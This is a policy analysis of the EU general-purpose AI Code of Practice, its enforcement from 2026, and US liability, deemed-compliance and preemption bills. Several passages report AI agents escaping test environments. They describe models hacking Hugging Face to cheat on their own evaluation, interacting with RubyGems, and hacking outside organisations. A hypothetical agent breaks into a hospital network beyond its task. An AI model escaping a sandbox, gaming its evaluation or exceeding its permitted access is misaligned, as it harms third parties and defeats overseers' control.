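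The Omnibus follows the same pattern in telling the Commission to request standards for high-risk AI systems that will support a "presumption of conformity". It also grants a strong privilege based on something other than a standard. Under a new paragraph in Article 42, high-risk systems that meet certain conditions in the EU's separate law on the cybersecurity of digital products "shall be deemed to comply" with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The Omnibus also rewrites the paragraph on assessing codes of practice, but adds no such wording there. The code likewise states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

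Suppose the AI Office suspects that a provider did too little to test whether its model could carry out cyberattacks. If a harmonised standard covered such tests and the provider had followed it, the Office would have to show that the provider had still failed in its duty. A signatory can present its adherence to the code as evidence, but the Office may find this insufficient and ask for more.

Following the code gives a company no presumption of compliance, but in practice this may matter less than it seems. The Commission has found the code adequate, so it would struggle to justify fining a company that had followed it faithfully. Article 101 allows fines only for intentional or negligent infringements, and a company could argue that following an officially accepted code shows it was not negligent. The Commission also has to prove an infringement before fining any company, signatory or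 not. The lack of a presumption therefore matters most in everyday supervision, where the provider has to demonstrate compliance.

Signatories' right to rely on the code may also be temporary. Read literally, it ends once a harmonised standard for general-purpose models appears. Signatories would then have to follow the standard or justify their own methods, even if the code was more demanding. The Omnibus's new request for standards covers high-risk systems, so it does not bring a standard for general-purpose models closer.

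### What signatories promise

The code has three chapters. Under the Transparency chapter, signatories agree to complete a standard form describing the model, keep it up to date, and share the relevant parts with the AI Office on request and with companies that build on the model. Under the Copyright chapter, they agree to adopt a copyright policy, follow machine-readable restrictions on web crawling, not bypass paywalls, reduce the risk that the model reproduces protected works, and give rightsholders a way to complain. These two chapters apply to providers of all general-purpose models.

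The Safety and Security chapter is much longer and applies to providers of models with systemic risk. Its ten commitments cover a model from development to retirement.

A signatory starts by writing a safety framework and giving the AI Office an unredacted copy. The framework sets out when the company will evaluate a model during development, which risk levels it will accept, and when it expects its models to exceed the highest risk level that existing models have reached. The company reviews the framework at least once a year while its model is on the market.

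The company then identifies the risks each model could create. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. It also has to look for others, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, it gathers outside evidence, tests the model, works out how harm could happen, and estimates how likely and severe that harm would be.

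After the analysis, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. It defines risk tiers in advance, usually by what a model can do, and adds a safety margin for uncertainty. If the risk is too high, the company must strengthen its safeguards, restrict or delay the model, or withdraw it. This is the most important promise in the code because it could stop a profitable release. But the company has a lot of discretion. It chooses the tiers and judges whether its model has reached them, so two signatories could follow the same procedure, get the same test results, and make different decisions.

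External evaluation is meant to limit that discretion. Both the company's staff and independent evaluators must test the model. The company can skip the external tests if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. After release, it must also give a suitable number of outside researchers free access to the model and promise not to sue them for testing in good faith.

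The company records the results in a model report and gives it to the AI Office by the time it releases the model. The report explains why the company considers the risk acceptable and describes its tests, safeguards and any external findings. If the company is acting in good faith and has provided an interim report, it can deliver the full version up to 15 business days after release. The code does not require the Office to approve the report before release. For their most capable models, companies generally update the report at least every six months.

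If something goes wrong, the deadline for a first incident report depends on the kind of harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report after the company learns of it |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or a cyberattack | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

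The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report is due within 60 days after that. The AI Act itself only requires reports "without undue delay", so the deadlines are one place where the code is more precise than the law.

Other commitments remain hard to interpret. Commitment 8 concerns who inside the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a signatory must allocate four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It must also describe the allocation in its safety framework, give the people concerned enough money, staff, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". The report's legal analysis and detailed checklist mainly cover the measure on allocating the four roles,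 because that measure most needed clarification. The report appeared in October 2026, fifteen months after the code and almost three months after enforcement began. Until then, the AI Office could hardly have treated an ordinary misunderstanding of that measure as bad faith.

Outsiders see little of this material because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026, as enforcement approached, OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work matches the code. Such an account helps readers find the relevant documents, but it is the company's description of its own conduct.

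### Full signature, partial signature and refusal

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral are among the companies that signed all three chapters. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter in 2025 and criticised the copyright provisions as overreach. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act.

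The Act's duties apply to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are established, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Companies cannot avoid these duties by declining to sign the Code, but their choice affects how they prove compliance.

| | Full signatory | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof for documentation and copyright duties | Adherence to the code | Its own measures, with an explanation | Its own measures, with an explanation |
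| Proof for systemic-risk duties | Adherence to the code | Adherence to the code | Its own measures, with an explanation |
| Likely focus of supervision | Whether it keeps its commitments | Its safety commitments, and separately its other measures | Whether its measures are adequate at all |
| Code commitments that count when the Commission sets a fine | All three chapters | Safety and Security only | None |

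xAI's position is slightly odd in law. Article 56 expressly allows partial adherence only in the other direction, for providers without systemic-risk models, who may limit themselves to the duties in Article 53. The Commission nevertheless accepts chapter-by-chapter signatures. A provider can even volunteer for the safety chapter when none of its models poses a systemic risk, provided it names the models it wants to cover, the European Commission explains in its FAQ.

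Signing only the safety chapter looks advantageous for xAI. Compliance with the safety duties is the most complicated to prove, and the chapter gives xAI an accepted way to prove it. xAI also avoids written copyright promises that rightsholders might later quote in court. However, it has to build and defend its own case that it complies with the documentation and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign the code and so has more freedom than signatories in how it complies, but the code still influences its compliance. The Commission suggests that non-signatories carry out a gap analysis against the code, so Meta may have to explain each departure from it. Meta would have much more freedom if the Commission had to judge its measures without a ready-made standard.

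The Commission expects to need more detail from non-signatories, including about changes to a model throughout its life. But it says only that they "may" receive more requests for information, which does not guarantee that signatories will receive fewer. A non-signatory that sent the AI Office unusually complete documents could reasonably object to receiving more requests than a signatory that sent poor ones.

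### From the grace period to the first requests

The year without enforcement ended on 2 August 2026. Since then, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), the AI Office has been able to demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate models and require access to them (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93), and impose fines (Article 101). The Act as adopted gave providers of models already on the market before August 2025 more time to comply, until August 2027, whether or not they signed the Code.

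In the year before fines were possible, the AI Office's promise to presume good faith did little for signatories. The Commission gave the example of cybersecurity, where a company might need time to implement the measures in Commitment 6. The promise could matter more now that companies can be fined. The FAQ gives no expiry date for it, but a signatory still missing basic security measures in late 2026 would have a hard time blaming the code's recent publication.

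The powers arrived around the time of a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the platform to cheat on their own evaluation, Stan reports. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post.

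The 36-person evaluation unit can draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and on the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office opened a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and another for businesses that build on their models. These channels could help the small team find breaches that companies would not report themselves.

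The Omnibus has both eased and added to the AI Office's staffing problem. It entitles the Office to "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the amount still depends on the annual budget. It also makes the Office the sole supervisor of many AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and of AI systems integrated into very large online platforms and search engines. Unless its budget grows with this workload, the Office will have less time to check whether signatories keep their promises.

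The AI Office labelled its first formal requests of 24 August 2026 "simple", but providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler. In an interview reported in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had asked how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. These subjects closely match the Code's safety chapter.

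The Office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Euractiv explains that if a company does not answer a request, the Commission can send another, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine. Stan notes that refusing to provide information is punishable even if the company has met all its other duties.

The Commission's public tone sharpened in September. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as ready to take every step necessary to make companies meet their obligations. On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". According to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), he also raised the possibility of recalling models, the strongest measure available under the Act, and the Commission had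 not previously done so in public in connection with specific incidents.

By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Office asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

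### Whether the Act reaches models in testing

The investigations have exposed a legal problem that affects the code's value. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some of the agents in these incidents were still in testing. Lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that this puts the incidents outside the AI Office's authority. The Commission disagrees, and told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties on systemic risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no consensus, because the Act regulates products and relies on concepts such as "placing on the market".

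Both sides have a reasonable argument. A test that attacks a real company's servers is hard to treat as purely internal research, and the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But if every duty applied from the first day of training, the exemption would give the largest models very little protection.

The code may help the Commission because its signatories promised to manage risks and report serious incidents throughout a model's life. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore cannot easily claim that they never expected questions about models in development. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that regulators could examine whether the companies had kept these commitments. But the fines in Article 101 are for infringements of the Act. If a court decided that the Act did not cover a model in testing, a company that broke a promise in the code about that model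 might lose only its reputation and the Office's trust.

This uncertainty affects incident reporting. OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face breach, according to Euractiv, and Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. In another incident, in May 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. OpenAI filed no formal report, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. According to the same article, the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. A signatory that has agreed to report serious breaches within five days can still dispute whether a particular breach was serious.

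### Whether signatories have received easier treatment

A full signatory does not need to design its own method of proving compliance or write a gap analysis. This benefit does not depend on how the AI Office behaves. Evidence of the lighter supervision that the Commission offered is harder to find in the public record.

Virkkunen said the Commission did not send its first security requests to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. Signatories have an advantage because they meet the AI Office in its taskforce and send it their frameworks and model reports. If most of the providers that received no request were signatories, the exchange of leniency for signing worked roughly as the Commission had described. But the reason she gave was dialogue, which a company can have without signing.

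The copyright requests were also based on companies' conduct. They went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The Act requires that summary whether or not a company has signed the code.

OpenAI and Anthropic are the clearest evidence that signing the code does not prevent formal requests. Both signed it in full and cooperated before the AI Office used its powers, but they still faced investigations, public warnings and several rounds of questions. Their agents had hacked other organisations, however, and the AI Office would be neglecting its job if it ignored such incidents because the developer had signed. A non-signatory with the same record might have fared worse, so these cases do not prove that signing is useless.

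A better comparison would be between signatories and non-signatories with similar models and no recent incident. This comparison can't be made from public information because Virkkunen did not name the companies that received requests. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately. Very few large developers have not signed the code, so Meta's experience alone could also decide the result. The Commission could make this comparison easier without naming companies by publishing how many requests each group received, how long companies had to answer, and how often it took further action.

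The RubyGems case could be read as leniency, since the AI Office knew about the incident, had no formal report, and remained in contact with OpenAI. But it might have treated a non-signatory the same way while the reporting threshold was uncertain. It is also unclear how a company would lose its easier treatment after breaking a promise, because Article 56 contains no procedure for expelling a signatory.

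By late November, the only publicly known steps were still requests for information. In an open letter that Uuk describes, civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to support evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them. With more verification, signatories would face closer checks than they may have expected. But if the Office checked non-signatories more closely still, signing would finally bring the advantage in supervision that the Commission advertised.

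## Liability shields, deemed compliance and preemption in US bills

SB 3444, a bill in the Illinois Senate, combined a liability shield with deemed compliance. Agreeing to the safety and security requirements of the EU code could have helped protect a developer from lawsuits over an accident that killed hundreds of people, even though in the EU, signing the code does not prove that a company has complied with the law. Bills in Congress would preempt state laws, but developers would take on binding federal duties rather than voluntary commitments in return.

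### The Illinois liability shield

Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in February 2026 with OpenAI's support, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). Until then, OpenAI had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills. OpenAI later rejected the bill's liability shield, and Anthropic opposed the bill. The bill returned to the Senate's Assignments committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

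The shield covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, or cost more than $100 million in computing. It applied only to "critical harms". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* defines these as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The shield would probably not have covered a billion-dollar cyberattack by criminals who directed a model themselves.

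A developer would not have been liable for a critical harm it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety and security protocol and a report on the particular model. The protocol had to describe the developer's tests, risk thresholds, safeguards and cybersecurity. The report had to summarise the test results and what the developer had done about any risks. The developer could redact trade secrets from both.

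These conditions required little of developers. The protocol had to explain "whether and how" the developer would use outside evaluators, so a developer could satisfy this by writing that it would not use any. The bill set no minimum for the tests or safeguards. It also required the developer to follow its protocol only "prior to the release" of the model, so a company that promised to monitor its model after release and then failed to could have argued that it still qualified. A developer did not have to publish either document if it foresaw no material difference between a new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

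A developer that had written a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU code's safety and security requirements, or by signing an agreement with a federal agency. The agreement had to require the developer to give the agency access to its models, help evaluate them, and let the government release information about models already on the market. The models did not have to pass the evaluation. In August 2025, OpenAI had asked California's governor to accept much the same two routes.

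A developer that used either route would be "deemed to have complied with subsection (a)", which contains both the publication requirements and the rule about intentional and reckless harm. A court would probably have read this as excusing the developer only from the publication requirements, but a developer could have argued that its EU or federal agreement protected it even if it had been reckless.

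The bill also accepted compliance with another state's "substantially similar" framework, so obeying California's safety law might have earned a developer protection in Illinois. The act would have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. Developers could therefore have lost their shield to a federal law that didn't replace it, giving them a reason to oppose such a law or demand a federal shield.

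### Protection through private certification

Under California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, the state attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been voluntary, but a developer that obtained it would have gained protection against claims for personal injury and property damage.

Supporters argued that specialist organisations could update safety standards faster than a legislature. Developers would have a reason to submit to outside scrutiny before an accident, and the attorney general could withdraw an organisation's authority if it did poor work. The exchange is more substantial than the one in SB 3444, because a developer could not earn a certificate simply by publishing its own plans.

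A certificate's value depends on its effect in court. A legislature can have it create a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which an injured person can overcome with evidence of carelessness. Or it can make the certificate a complete defence, so the injured person loses even with good evidence unless an exception applies. A complete defence therefore shifts most of the decision about whether the developer was careful from the court to the certifier.

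### One accident under each rule

Suppose a developer releases an AI agent trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and a delivery company uses it to plan routes. To get information it needs, the agent breaks into a hospital group's network and accidentally disables medical equipment. This kills or seriously injures 120 patients, whose losses come to $1.2 billion, and the hospitals lose another $200 million.

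The developer's pre-release tests had shown the agent breaking into other systems in two of a hundred runs. An extra safeguard would have cost $5 million and reduced the chance of an accident like this by half a percentage point. The developer judged the risk small and released the model without the safeguard. It had published a protocol and a report, and had followed the protocol.

Under ordinary negligence law, the patients have to show that the developer owed them reasonable care and failed to take it, and that this failure caused their injuries. Under a test of reasonable care that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, a precaution is required if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the chance of preventing it. Here that figure is 0.005 × $1.4 billion, or $7 million, and the safeguard costs only $5 million. A court could therefore find the developer negligent,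 though it might make the delivery company, or hospitals that had neglected their own security, pay part of the damages.

Under SB 3444, the patients would have had to show that the developer was reckless, not just careless. Recklessness generally means knowing of a serious and unjustifiable risk and ignoring it. The patients could point to the two failed tests, but the developer would answer that it had considered the results and followed its published procedure. If the court accepted this, the patients would recover nothing from the developer.

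Now suppose the accident injures only 90 people, whose losses come to $900 million, and the hospitals again lose $200 million. This is not a critical harm, because it affects fewer than 100 people and causes less than $1 billion in property damage. The shield does not apply, so the developer may owe the full $1.1 billion, even though the bill would have protected it from paying for the larger accident.

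| Rule | What injured people must show to recover from the developer | 90 people injured | 120 people injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Carelessness caused their injuries | Up to $1.1 billion | Up to $1.4 billion |
| SB 3444 | Carelessness in the smaller accident; intent or recklessness in the larger | Up to $1.1 billion | Nothing unless they prove intent or recklessness |
| Certificate as a presumption of care | Carelessness, with enough evidence to overcome the certificate | Up to $1.1 billion, but harder to win | Up to $1.4 billion, but harder to win |
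| Certificate as a complete defence | The certificate was invalid or an exception applied | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |

### Arguments over liability protection

The example shows how a shield can weaken the incentive to take precautions. Without the shield, spending $5 million on the safeguard saves the developer an expected $7 million in damages. With the SB 3444 shield, the safeguard saves nothing in damages from this accident, as long as the decision to omit it was careless rather than reckless. The developer may still pay for the safeguard out of conscience or to protect its reputation and keep customers, but it no longer has the prospect of a lawsuit as a reason to do so.

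The shield is also worth most to developers with dangerous models. It saves a developer with a 0.1% chance each year of causing the larger accident about $1.4 million a year in expected damages, and one with a 2% chance about $28 million. Under SB 3444, both would have had to meet the same requirements, a protocol and a report, so the shield would have appealed most to the developer whose promises the public had most reason to question.

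Gabriel Weil, a law professor, criticised the liability shield in Illinois's SB 3444. The bill would have removed ordinary liability for the largest harms, where Weil considered it already too weak. In a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic AI risk, he had proposed making developers liable for some harms even if they had been careful, because injured people may be unable to prove negligence when nobody knows which precautions would have worked. He also argued that courts should award punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to disaster, because the worst accidents could cost more than any company or insurer could pay.

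Developers can reasonably complain that negligence law makes their liability hard to predict. A jury that has just heard about 120 injured patients may think the failed tests were an obvious warning, even if they looked minor among thousands of other results. Fear of such verdicts could delay useful models or discourage smaller companies from competing. A presumption based on a demanding certificate would reduce this uncertainty while still letting patients show that the developer had been careless. The Illinois shield offered developers the same certainty but required much less of them.

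Even if ordinary liability is kept, it applies only after someone has been hurt, and a bankrupt company cannot pay damages. Injured patients would also need the developer's internal test results as evidence, which mandatory reports could help them find. This is one reason to combine disclosure with liability rather than trade one for the other.

### Deemed compliance under the state safety laws

Illinois did not pass SB 3444 but enacted a different kind of safety law, SB 315, which requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Several other law firms give the same date, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 7 July.

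Illinois's SB 315 closely follows California's SB 53 and the amended version of New York's RAISE Act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The three laws therefore share SB 53's basic duties on safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. California also requires regular summaries of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models, and it protects employees who report serious dangers.

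| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |

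In Illinois and California, developers have only 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard while keeping its own. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that wants to use the federal standard must tell the office. The state then deems the developer compliant with California's reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and a failure to meet that standard violates California law.

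This clause is much narrower than what OpenAI had requested the month before the governor signed the law. It covers incident reporting but not the duty to publish and follow a framework, and, unlike SB 3444, it does not accept a signed agreement as compliance. It can even give a voluntary federal standard legal force, because a developer that chose to rely on a federal guidance document designated by the office would have to follow it or face a penalty in California.

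Illinois's audit requirement makes it harder for a federal law to substitute for state requirements. Federal rules that required frameworks and incident reports but no audit might come close to California's requirements but would fall short of Illinois's. New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement too, but it disappeared during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

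The audit checks whether a developer complied with its own framework. A developer that commits to two weeks of testing for cyberattack risks and completes them can pass even if competent testing would take two months. The requirement makes promises harder to break but not more ambitious. It may even give a developer a reason to promise less, since a demanding framework creates more chances to fail.

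Illinois's AI safety law requires developers to publish redacted audit reports, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Illinois also reserved AI regulation to the state, so cities such as Chicago cannot add stricter rules. The state may soon want Congress not to preempt state rules in the same way.

### What Congress would take from the states

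The three frontier laws are already similar, although developers argue that different rules in each state are costly. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes them as essentially a national framework. For the developers these laws cover, the main benefits of preemption would therefore be protection from future state laws and some relief from duplicate paperwork.

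Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It contains many of the safety requirements in the state laws, along with a federal programme for voluntary model testing, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In return, it would displace, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that this could include all three frontier laws.

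The pair then turned one part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Three senators have negotiated a separate bill. The table compares what each proposal would require of developers and what authority it would take from states.

| Proposal | What developers would owe | What states would lose | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Safety duties similar to those in the state laws | Laws specifically on AI model development, for three years | Draft released in June 2026; one part became the FRONTIER Act |
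| FRONTIER Act | Incident reports from all frontier developers; frameworks and audits from large ones; continuing outside assessment of the largest | Their own rules on disclosure, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, with no end date | Introduced on 23 July 2026 and sent to two House committees |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's Senate draft | A duty to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and compliance with orders blocking unsafe models | State AI laws, to an extent not yet public | Under negotiation in September 2026, with no published text |

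In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, calls the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but argues that its sweeping preemption makes it harmful on balance as written (Bullock, 2026). The public could be worse off even if developers complied with every new federal duty, because those duties might protect it less than the state laws the draft would block.

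The three-year limit would give developers time to work under one set of rules and let states act again if the federal law proved weak. The prospect of renewed state regulation would also keep some pressure on developers to support improvements. But states might lose momentum during those years, and Congress could extend the ban without strengthening developers' duties.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act has six listed sponsors, three from each party (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It would impose more duties on developers as their revenue and AI spending grow. The bill uses the same computing threshold as the state laws, more than 10²⁶ operations (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

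Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, undergo an annual audit, and report on the risks of using its models internally. If a developer's revenue exceeded $5 billion and its AI spending reached $10 billion over the same period, a licensed outside organisation would assess its safety practices at least every six months.

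This last requirement goes further than the Illinois audit because the outside organisation would judge whether the framework was adequate, as well as whether the developer had followed it. The government would also set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. For the largest developers, the federal bill could therefore set a higher baseline than any of the three state laws.

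Safeguards would meet the test of adequacy if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A model that offered benefits worth $50 billion could pass even if it had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because the expected damage would be $10 billion. The people exposed to the damage might receive little of the benefit, but the bill does not require the assessor to consider this.

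Most violations would carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An initial order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals possible on new findings. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to up to ten years in prison.

Developers would get some protection in return, because these orders would be the only way a federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill limits the federal government's other options but gives it a stronger and more clearly defined power than a voluntary agreement would.

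The preemption clause bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. The word "new" could cause disputes, since a state might claim that its existing laws survive. The sponsors seem to intend otherwise. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws the clause is meant to preempt.

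If the clause covers existing laws, it could leave a gap between state and federal requirements, because it has no delayed start date, while large developers would have a year before they had to publish frameworks or undergo audits under the federal law. If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027, California could lose the power to enforce its framework requirement that day, but the federal equivalent would not apply until January 2028. Outside assessments of the largest developers might begin even later, because the government must first license someone to carry them out.

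The responsible official could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. If better training methods let developers build dangerous models with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them. States might not be able to fill the whole gap, because the ban on state incident-reporting rules also applies to developers below the federal threshold.

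States could not set a higher standard than the federal one in the areas covered, but they could still enforce laws that apply to everyone, regulate many uses of AI, protect minors and decide what AI their own agencies buy. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules, though a federal lawsuit would put theirs on hold.

The bill does not give developers a liability shield. In the hospital example, the patients could probably still sue the developer for negligence, because negligence law does not target AI companies. Suing the licensed assessor would be much harder, because the assessor would be immune unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury, and the patients would have to prove this with clear and convincing evidence. The hospitals could not recover their financial losses from the assessor. This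 immunity may persuade qualified organisations to take on risky work, but it removes much of their incentive to be more careful than their licence requires.

### The Senate negotiations

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill from Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. The draft would require developers to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would let the government block unsafe models, though a company could challenge such a decision in federal court. It would also override state AI laws.

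A duty of this kind could adapt better than a fixed list of documents. As developers learned how to prevent a new danger, failing to prevent it could become a breach without Congress rewriting the law. But the duty's value would depend on who could enforce it and whether injured people could use it in court. By mid-September, the senators had published no text answering these questions.

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that the senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go. Stan adds that the senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to require developers to work with government experts.

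Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a separate set of principles for legislation, but not a bill, on 7 October. Stiffler (2026) reports in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* that they include mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers. Congress had by then stalled on AI ahead of the November election, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Cantwell unveils AI safety framework as Congress stalls ahead of election* (2026).

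Supporters of preemption do not necessarily want weak rules. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) argues that a federal framework could help both consumers and industry, but only if it replaces a costly and confusing patchwork of state laws. The privacy group EPIC, which has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025, contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). If EPIC is right, developers that want relief from state laws need Congress to act, so legislators are in a strong position to demand better safety practices in return.

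## US federal pledges made in place of binding rules

While Congress negotiates over these bills, the White House under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump has relied on voluntary written pledges from AI developers to test and secure their models. This is the loosest form of the exchange because neither administration has published a promise of leniency in return. Outsiders can only infer the government's side of the deal from what happened before and after each pledge.

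### The 2023 commitments

On 21 July 2023, seven companies agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text of the commitments is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

The main safety promise was to red-team major new models by having people try to make them cause harm. Company staff and outside experts would test whether a model could help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, control physical systems, or copy itself. The companies also agreed to share information about dangers, guard the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of unreleased models, reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish a report on each significant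 new model. The remaining commitments covered labels for AI-generated audio and images, research on societal risks, and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The companies said they intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". This wording does not specify federal regulations or address laws that cover only some of the issues. California's SB 53, for example, requires safety frameworks and incident reports but not labels on AI-generated images. A company could argue that SB 53 had replaced its promises on testing but not its promise on labels, and a critic could reply that all eight commitments remain in force until a law covers most of them.

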